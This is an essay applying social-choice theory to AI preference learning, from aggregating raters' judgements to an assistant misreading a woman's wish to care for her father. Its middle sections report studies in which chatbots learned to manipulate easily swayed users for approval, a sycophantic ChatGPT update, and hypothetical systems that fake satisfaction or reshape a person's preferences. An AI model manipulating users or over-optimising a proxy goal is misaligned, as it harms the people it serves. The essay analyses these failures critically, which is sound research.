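If each man may decide what he reads, the lewd man reading the book is better than nobody reading it, because he wants to read it. Nobody reading it is better than the prude reading it, because the prude doesn't want to. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it. These judgements form a cycle, so whichever outcome we choose, another is better.

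Sen concluded that we should sometimes reject even a unanimous preference. The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied in 1974 that the two men should be free to trade their rights. If the prude agrees to read the book and the lewd man agrees not to, they both get something they prefer. Sen objected that they could hardly enforce such a contract, and that either might refuse it because he believes in minding his own business. Chang answers that if either man refuses for that reason, the preference is no longer unanimous, so the conflict disappears.

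Counting only personal preferences also breaks the circle. The lewd man reads the book and the prude doesn't, which is what each wants for himself, but both would prefer that the prude read it and the lewd man didn't. Ignoring external preferences makes sense when it protects Bob from people who dislike him, but here neither man wants that protection. Gibbard's solution therefore seems better, provided that both men agree to the trade.

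### A different line from the one between oneself and the world

Dworkin's distinction looks very similar to the one between self-directed and world-directed preferences, and both give the same results for Ann, Bob and their supporters. The results differ for people whose wishes for themselves depend on their views about others.

Suppose a man wants to use less water, on condition that other people get more. His wish is self-directed, because it is about what he does, and a neighbour saving water wouldn't satisfy it. But Dworkin would not count it, because he thought such wishes were "parasitic" on external preferences. He thought the same of a white student's wish to have only white classmates.

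| Preference | What is it about? | Does Dworkin count it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob's wish for the place** | Himself | Yes |
| **Carla's wish for Ann to have it** | The world | No |
| **The man's wish to use less water so that others get more** | Himself | No |
| **A white applicant's wish for a law school to exclude black people, to improve his own chances** | The world | Yes |

The last case resembles that of the landlord who wanted a station so that his rents would rise. The applicant wants the law school to adopt a policy, but Dworkin counts this preference as personal because the applicant wants the policy for what he will get from it. The wish for a remote forest to survive isn't about what any person does or gets, so it has no obvious place in Dworkin's distinction, just as it had none among Schwartz's personal and social values.

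Chang thinks Dworkin goes too far in the case of the man who saves water. If the man's wish counts for nothing, a government would have a reason to make him use more, and to discourage environmentalists from recycling, however much satisfaction they get from it. Chang would count what people want for their own lives even if they want it for moral or political reasons. But that rule seems to count the preference of the student who wants only white classmates, since he too wants something for his own life. Like Paul the carpenter, he can get it only by controlling who else is there.

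It can also be hard to tell whether a preference is external. Chang notes that Dworkin never defined the "goods" that personal preferences are about. If they include the pleasure of seeing a friend succeed, Carla has a personal preference for Ann to get the place. Dworkin accepted that motives are often mixed. Someone who wants shops to keep pornography out of their windows may disapprove of other people buying it and also not want to see it himself. Dworkin would allow a restriction in such cases if it did no serious damage to those who lost out.

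Dworkin didn't expect voters to separate their motives, which is why he thought people need rights. If prejudice is likely to decide a vote on some freedom, a right should stop the majority from restricting it. Hart found this paradoxical, because it implies that people have fewer rights as their society becomes more tolerant.

### Combining raters' judgements

Companies that train chatbots on people's comparisons of answers face the same question, often without addressing it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when raters disagree, fitting one score to each answer amounts to holding an election. The usual method treats raters as interchangeable and disagreement as noise. It ranks answers by a version of the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule, if it has unlimited comparisons and can assign any score to any answer.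 An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative.

Suppose 100 raters compare three answers to a medical question. Sixty like directness, and the other 40 like some caution.

| Answer | Rank given by the 60 | Rank given by the 40 | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No caveats** | 1st | 3rd | 60% |
| **One caveat** | 2nd | 1st | 70% |
| **Many caveats** | 3rd | 2nd | 20% |

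The answer with one caveat wins under the Borda count, although most raters prefer the one without caveats. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often keep only the majority's verdict on each pair of answers. The answer without caveats would then win, because it beats each of the others by 60 to 40. It also wins under the Borda count if the company adds three near-copies of the answer with one caveat and raters split evenly between the copies, because each copy then scores only 58 per cent.

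*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says the central welfare question is whose preferences a model follows. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) holds that one model for everyone requires a weighted sum of people's scores, and that unequal weights need a strong justification. But even if everyone gets equal weight, someone still has to decide which of their preferences should count. A paid rater often judges an answer to somebody else's question, so her preference may be about what another person gets, and her choice doesn't show whether she was thinking of that person or of herself. A company that followed Dworkin strictly might therefore have to discard much of its data.

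Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, used Sen's result to argue that no model trained democratically on human feedback can respect every user's private preferences. But Mishra's example doesn't produce this conflict. Two raters choose between calling a political party fascist, calling it not fascist, and saying the matter is complicated. One ranks "complicated" first, "fascist" second and "not fascist" last. The other ranks "not fascist" first, "complicated" second and "fascist" last. The second rater's ranking respects both private choices that Mishra wants to protect, as well as the raters' only shared preference, for "complicated" over "fascist". Sen's circle arises only if people care enough about each other's private choices to give up their own.

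Mishra concluded that developers should build models for particular groups of users. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) goes further and proposes fitting models to individuals. In its hypothetical example, 60 per cent of raters prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer caveats, so a model trained on the average suits only the majority. Personalised models can satisfy everyone if each person cares only about the answers they get themselves.

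But people also have views about what chatbots should tell others. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that some people say chatbots "should never" do something, while others would allow a behaviour "if requested" but not by default. People's choices between two answers don't record this difference. Someone who wants chatbots never to imitate humans may be thinking of other people's conversations as well as her own, but personalising a model for her would fulfil that wish only in her own conversations.

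*A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) favours serving individual preferences within universal ethical limits, but somebody has to choose those limits. A rule against helping a user to harass his former wife protects a woman who isn't part of the conversation. Even Dworkin would count her preference not to be harassed, because it is about what happens to her. But a rule against writing the user erotic stories might rest only on other people's dislike of his reading them.

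## How would a bad division distort value learning?

A rule about whose preferences count doesn't help if a system has misunderstood what somebody wants. Suppose Joan wants to look after her father, Peter, who can no longer cook or wash by himself. An AI system manages her diary, money and correspondence according to what it has learned about her preferences. Joan wants Peter to be comfortable and wants to help make him so, but mostly she wants the two together. A system that recognises only preferences about the world and preferences about oneself has to fit this wish into those categories, and it could go wrong in several ways.

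| What the system does with the wish | What happens to Joan |
|---|---|
| **Files it as world-directed** | A professional carer replaces her |
| **Files it as self-directed, and judges success by how she feels** | She believes she is caring for Peter when she isn't |
| **Combines it with her other wishes by the wrong rule** | Her time with Peter disappears, or crowds out everything else |
| **Splits it into two wishes** | It counts twice, or she gets both halves but not what she wanted |

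The studies below examine such errors in AI systems' goals in general. None of them tested a division between preferences about the world and preferences about oneself, so applying them to Joan requires some argument.

### Leaving out who does the caring

A system that classifies Joan's wish to look after her father, Peter, as world-directed considers only his comfort. If a professional would look after him slightly better, the system hires one and fills Joan's time with paid work to pay for it. This mistake could stay hidden for years if Peter prefers Joan to any other carer, because the system will then keep her in the role for his comfort. It will show once he has dementia and no longer knows who is washing him, because the system will then replace Joan with anyone who does the job better.

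*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) helps explain why the system wouldn't stop at a sensible compromise. In the paper's model, the world has a list of attributes and the person wants more of each, but the machine's goal includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. The paper proves that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could still give up a little of a missing attribute to gain a little more of something in its goal, so it would not have finished.

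Suppose *c* measures Peter's comfort and *p* measures Joan's part in his care. Neither can fall below zero, and limited time and money keep *c*² + *p*² from exceeding 100. Joan values the sum, *c* + *p*. If *c* is 6 and *p* is 8, she values the outcome at 14. A system that counts only comfort will raise *c* to 10, which forces *p* to 0, and she values that outcome at only 10. Raising *c* from 9.9 to 10 adds just 0.1 to Peter's comfort but lowers *p* from about 1.4 to 0.

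Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that, under a further condition on a person's values, pursuing an incomplete goal can make that person arbitrarily badly off if the attributes missing from the goal can fall far enough. They illustrated this with a simulated content recommendation system. Its designers cared about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the system's goal included only the first two. Total value rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

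Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that the missing attributes may not be able to fall that far. If Joan is overstretched and starts with a *c* of 3 and a *p* of 4, the system raises her total from 7 to 10 even though it ignores her part completely. Neth also objects that the further condition excludes anyone who thinks there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes a more plausible condition, which Joan meets if she would rather keep the present arrangement than have no part in Peter's care, however good the carer. If she meets it, a system that ignores her part and keeps optimising will eventually leave her worse off than she is now.

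These proofs concern the long run and don't establish how soon the harm arrives. But in 2023 Leo Gao and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall when they optimised language models against a simplified score, which is good experimental evidence that incomplete goals can do harm. It is a fairly safe inference that leaving out a preference about oneself would do the same, since the first proof holds whatever the attributes are about.

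### Changing Joan instead

If the system classes the wish as self-directed, it may find it easier to make Joan feel that she is caring for Peter than to help her do it. This classification ought to be safer, because nobody else can do Joan's caring for her. But the system needs some way to tell whether she has got what she wanted, and the easiest is to ask her or track her mood. By either measure, the feeling could be enough. In a modest version of Nozick's experience machine, the system could let her choose Peter's meals from a menu that the care home ignores, and send her a message every night to thank her for her help.

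It could also change what Joan wants. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke observes that we can satisfy a preference by changing either the world or the preference so that the two match. Zinke imagines a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes people's unsatisfied preferences and makes them strongly want whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, they will want it to be even. A less powerful system might send Joan articles about exhausted carers until she was content never to visit.

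Zinke thinks it is sometimes acceptable to change people's preferences. If a teenager with a terrible voice longs to be a pop star, her parents may be right to interest her in painting. Zinke suggests satisfying people's existing preferences where possible and changing them only where it isn't. But she doubts that anyone who values only the satisfaction of preferences can justify this rule. The justification seems to come from something else, such as people's autonomy.

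Joan presumably has a meta-preference against anybody tampering with her feelings for her father, but Zinke argues that one could change the meta-preference first, and then the tampering would no longer violate it. Armstrong has a better defence against tampering, because his utility function records what a person wants at a particular time. A system that serves Joan's preferences as they were in March gains nothing by making her want less in April. But her preferences will change for ordinary reasons too, and once somebody updates the function to match them, this protection is gone. Armstrong also expects people to resist any machine-made summary of their preferences, and suggested that if the function seemed safe, the AI might overcome this resistance by subtly steering the person's preferences towards it.

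In 2024 Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to define the aim of a system that can influence how people's preferences change. Each one either risked influence that people would object to or made the system too cautious. Later that year Marcus Williams, Carroll and others trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users, and some learned to manipulate users to get it. Even when only 2 per cent of users were easy to manipulate, the chatbots learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else.

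In a milder case involving real users, OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 that had made ChatGPT flatter people excessively. It later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. So it is well established that training on approval can produce a system that pleases people instead of helping them. But the concern that a system would make real people want less so that it can satisfy them more easily still rests on an argument about incentives, because neither the flattery nor the simulations show this happening.

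### The right wishes in the wrong proportions

Suppose the system records everything Joan wants but combines her wishes badly. If it adds them up, it weighs an hour with Peter against an hour of anything else. A pay rise could then make an hour of work count for more than an hour with him, and the system might leave her no time with him at all.

If the system uses a smooth minimum, in which the least satisfied wish counts most, it may protect her caring when she would rather it didn't. While Peter is in hospital and the nurses do everything, the system fills her evenings with visits that he sleeps through. After he dies, her wish to care for him can never be met. Satisfying her other wishes for herself can then barely raise the minimum, so the system would do little to help her take up the piano again. Armstrong would allow the zero point of such a wish to move, which could solve the problem,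 but only if somebody notices that it needs moving.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, extend Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work to errors of this kind. Their system wants more of everything that the person wants more of, but it may trade these things off differently. They looked at achievable situations in which nothing can improve without something else getting worse, and proved that if the person would hate one of these situations, some possible system of this kind would aim for it. In their example, a restaurant's AI manager cares about both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction. One such manager would serve as many meals as possible and let satisfaction fall to nothing. Joan could similarly end up spending every waking hour with Peter, or never seeing him.

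Another of their results suggests that a division can be right about most preferences and still lead to a bad outcome. Suppose an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction, giving four possible settings, one of which makes two trains collide. If the system values the other three settings exactly as people do but mistakenly ranks the collision highest, it will choose the collision. Even with thousands of settings, a single mistake like this could be enough to cause a bad choice, unless people regard some of the outcomes as perfect.

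Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they show only that such systems are possible, not that training is likely to produce them. They also consider a system whose power to optimise grows without limit. One remedy they mention is a "quantilizer", which picks from the better options instead of always taking its top-ranked one. This would make an extreme timetable for Joan less likely, even if the system had her trade-offs wrong.

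### Counting one wish twice

Joan might say on Monday that she can't bear the thought of her father being neglected, and on Tuesday that she wants to be there for him. Armstrong's procedure might group these as the same wish. But if the system first classifies Monday's remark as a preference about the world and Tuesday's as a preference about herself, it may never compare them.

Suppose looking after Peter has a weight of 6 for Joan, and a job in another city has a weight of 10. If the system counts the first wish once, she takes the job. If it splits that wish into a preference about the world and a preference about herself, and gives each the full weight of 6, caring for Peter outweighs the job by 12 to 10 and the system turns the job down for her. This differs from the double counting Dworkin worried about, in which a person's wish counts again through her supporters, because both counts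 here come from Joan's own wish.

Giving each half a weight of 3 fixes the arithmetic, but the preference is still badly divided. If the system has recorded Tuesday's half as a wish to be a caring person, it can satisfy both halves by hiring a nurse for Peter and finding Joan volunteer work in a hospice. Peter is then comfortable and Joan is caring for somebody, but she still isn't looking after her father. The case against this error rests only on argument, though the arithmetic is hard to dispute.

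### How a learner could misread her

Joan visits Peter every evening, and she could have as many motives as the student who offered to spend time with a lonely classmate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies systems that infer people's goals from their actions, and notes that such ambiguity is typical. Watching Joan make the same visit a hundred more times would not resolve it, but it might help to see her in different circumstances, such as deciding whether to visit when a good carer is available.

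As with Armstrong's man eating cake, the system also needs an assumption that doesn't come from Joan's behaviour, and a wrong one can put her wish in the wrong category. Suppose she looks after Peter because she can't afford a carer. If the system thinks she could have hired one, it will conclude that she wants to do the work herself. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines mistakes about which options a person had, and finds that some are harmless but others are extremely harmful. Or suppose Joan could afford a carer but wrongly believes that a stranger would rob her father. If the system knows the local carers are honest and assumes that she knows it too, it will draw the same false conclusion.

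An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022), examines which errors the standard assumptions are robust to. If a system assumes that people always do what is best for their goals, any departure from that can mislead it. It does better to assume that people make mistakes but choose better options more often. It can then work out the best course of action for anyone who is more likely to choose the best option than any other. But neither assumption is robust to errors about what the person's actions lead to or how much she discounts the future.

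These results set a high standard by requiring the inferred goal to recommend exactly the right behaviour. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct assumption to lead to nearly correct recommendations, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines how far small mistakes lead to small errors.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a tiny mistake about how a person behaves can lead to a huge error about what she wants. But they had to invent a person whose oddities affected exactly the actions that the system happened to see. They also showed that, under a more natural assumption, the error about her goals is at most proportional to the mistake about her behaviour. The assumption is roughly that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate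 more rewarding never leads her to choose vanilla.

They also recorded ten people steering a simulated spacecraft towards a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The closer the system's model came to how people really flew, the better the system could infer where the pad was. *Human irrationality* (2021) supports the same advice. In its simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did much more damage than the irrationality itself.

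This is encouraging, but Hong and colleagues assumed that the data pointed to a single goal. Joan's evening visits fit more than one, so even a perfect model of her behaviour might not show whether she came for Peter's sake, her own, or both.

Asking people for their judgements creates a similar problem, because a rater's choice between two answers doesn't record whom she was thinking of. In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell called such unrecorded differences "hidden context" and showed that they lead ordinary training to combine judgements by a voting rule called the Borda count. They proposed estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of one. The company could tell from a wide range that something was wrong, but not that the raters had been thinking of different people.

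### In defence of the line

Armstrong could accept much of this and still defend his division as a precaution, because one mistake about Joan would be worse than the other. If she only wants Peter to be comfortable and the system wrongly protects her part in his care, she spends some evenings on chores she would gladly hand over, and she can say so. But if she wants to look after him herself and the system gives the job to someone else, he may die before anyone discovers the mistake. This is a good reason to lean towards the self-directed category when in doubt, though a weaker one if Joan is close to collapse. It doesn't help with the part of her wish that belongs to both categories.

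Joan's meta-preferences could also count against treating her father as a task to delegate. Armstrong argues, too, that a clever system should avoid mistakes that ordinary people would easily recognise. Even a rough version of people's preferences would surely show that they don't want a system to end all meaningful human contact just because contact is sometimes painful. But replacing Joan with an excellent carer isn't such an obvious disaster, and many people would think it a kindness.

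The AI safety researcher Charlie Steiner liked Armstrong's plan more than most, but distrusted the part meant to correct the rest. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, he writes that people often say things about how to reason with their preferences that "would be disastrous if implemented". He thinks adding more layers of such reasoning makes a system less trustworthy, and compares the plan to drawing a dam before learning how water and concrete behave. He also thinks a system trained only to predict people might describe them in terms so unlike their own that nothing in its description corresponds to what they value. Steiner doesn't discuss the division between preferences about the world and preferences about oneself, but his worry applies to it, because a system with no concept of looking after one's father can't put the wish to do so in either category.

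One reader replied that a system could list all the reasonable interpretations of what a person wants, find situations where those interpretations conflict, and ask about those situations. It might ask Joan whether she would mind if a carer she trusted did everything. Steiner answered that people's answers about situations far from their own can be unreliable, partly because they want to preserve their self-image. Joan might say she wants to do everything herself because any other answer sounds heartless.

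### Managing without two categories

Instead of filing Joan's wish, the system could ask her to score four situations.

| | Joan helps to look after Peter | Joan has no part in it |
|---|---|---|
| **Peter is comfortable** | 10 | 3 |
| **Peter is uncomfortable** | 1 | 0 |

If she had two separate wishes, the best situation would score only 4, with 3 for Peter's comfort and 1 for her part. The other 6 comes from having both together. We can write her score as

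3*C* + *P* + 6*CP*

where *C* is 1 if Peter is comfortable and 0 if he isn't, and *P* is 1 if Joan helps and 0 if she doesn't. A system that stores these three numbers doesn't have to decide what kind of wish it is. It won't swap her for a nurse or send her to a hospice, because either would lose most of the points.

The system could add more features, such as whether Peter knows she is there, and let each vary by degrees. But each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of situations, so ten make 1,024, more than anyone will score. The system would have to guess which features matter together, and a division of preferences might still help it make a first guess. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests giving a range where a person can't settle on one score, or keeping several scores separate instead of combining them into one total.

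Another approach, which Armstrong himself suggests, is to ask people how they want their wishes combined. Joan might say that she wants at least two evenings a week with Peter and is flexible about the rest. Her rule is easy to understand and follow, though it is neither a sum nor a smooth minimum. She can probably answer questions about her father more reliably than questions about "identity preferences" in general.

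The system could also make changes gradually. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that a person can do well if she keeps revising the machine's goal. Neth objects that their method requires her to measure everything that matters, and that if she could do that, she wouldn't need an incomplete goal. He suggests stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse and looking for a better goal. For example, the system might try a carer on Tuesdays and ask Joan about it after a month. This wouldn't always find the best arrangement, and it works only if she can still go back to the old one and the system hasn't influenced her answer.

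*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* goes further, arguing that instead of trying to match preferences, AI systems should follow standards that suit their social roles and are negotiated by the people affected. A good human assistant would not remove Joan as her father's carer without asking her, or let her believe that she was choosing his meals when she wasn't. Such standards would prevent the worst results of treating her wish as only about the world or only about herself, but the assistant would still need to know how many evenings to keep free. In 2025 Joe Edelman, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Ryan Lowe and others developed this approach with "thick models of value", which aim to distinguish lasting values from passing preferences and to show how one person's choices depend on other people. These models seem well suited to wishes like Joan's, but they are a research proposal, and the researchers have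 not shown that they would interpret her correctly.

### Rules for today's chatbots

In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic tells its Claude models to consider what a user is asking for, the deeper goals behind the request, unstated standards the answer should meet, the user's right to make her own decisions, and her wellbeing. They should also consider harm to other people. If Joan asked for a list of care homes, Claude should normally provide one, but it might also notice that she sounded exhausted or that Peter hadn't agreed to move.

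OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, tells them to help users within limits that protect other people, and not to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users. In October 2025 OpenAI added guidance on supporting users' relationships with other people and not encouraging users to depend on the chatbot. A model that followed these rules would not try to talk Joan out of seeing Peter just to make her easier to satisfy.

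Both documents separate what a user wants from what is good for her and from what happens to others, which is closer to asking whose interests are at stake. Neither divides her wishes into those about the world and those about herself. But looking after Peter may be bad for Joan's health and no better for him than professional care, so a model that considered only her wellbeing and the effects on others would advise her to stop. Her right to decide for herself protects her wish, and in a conversation she can insist on that right. A system that can book carers while she is at work must already be set up to leave that decision to her.
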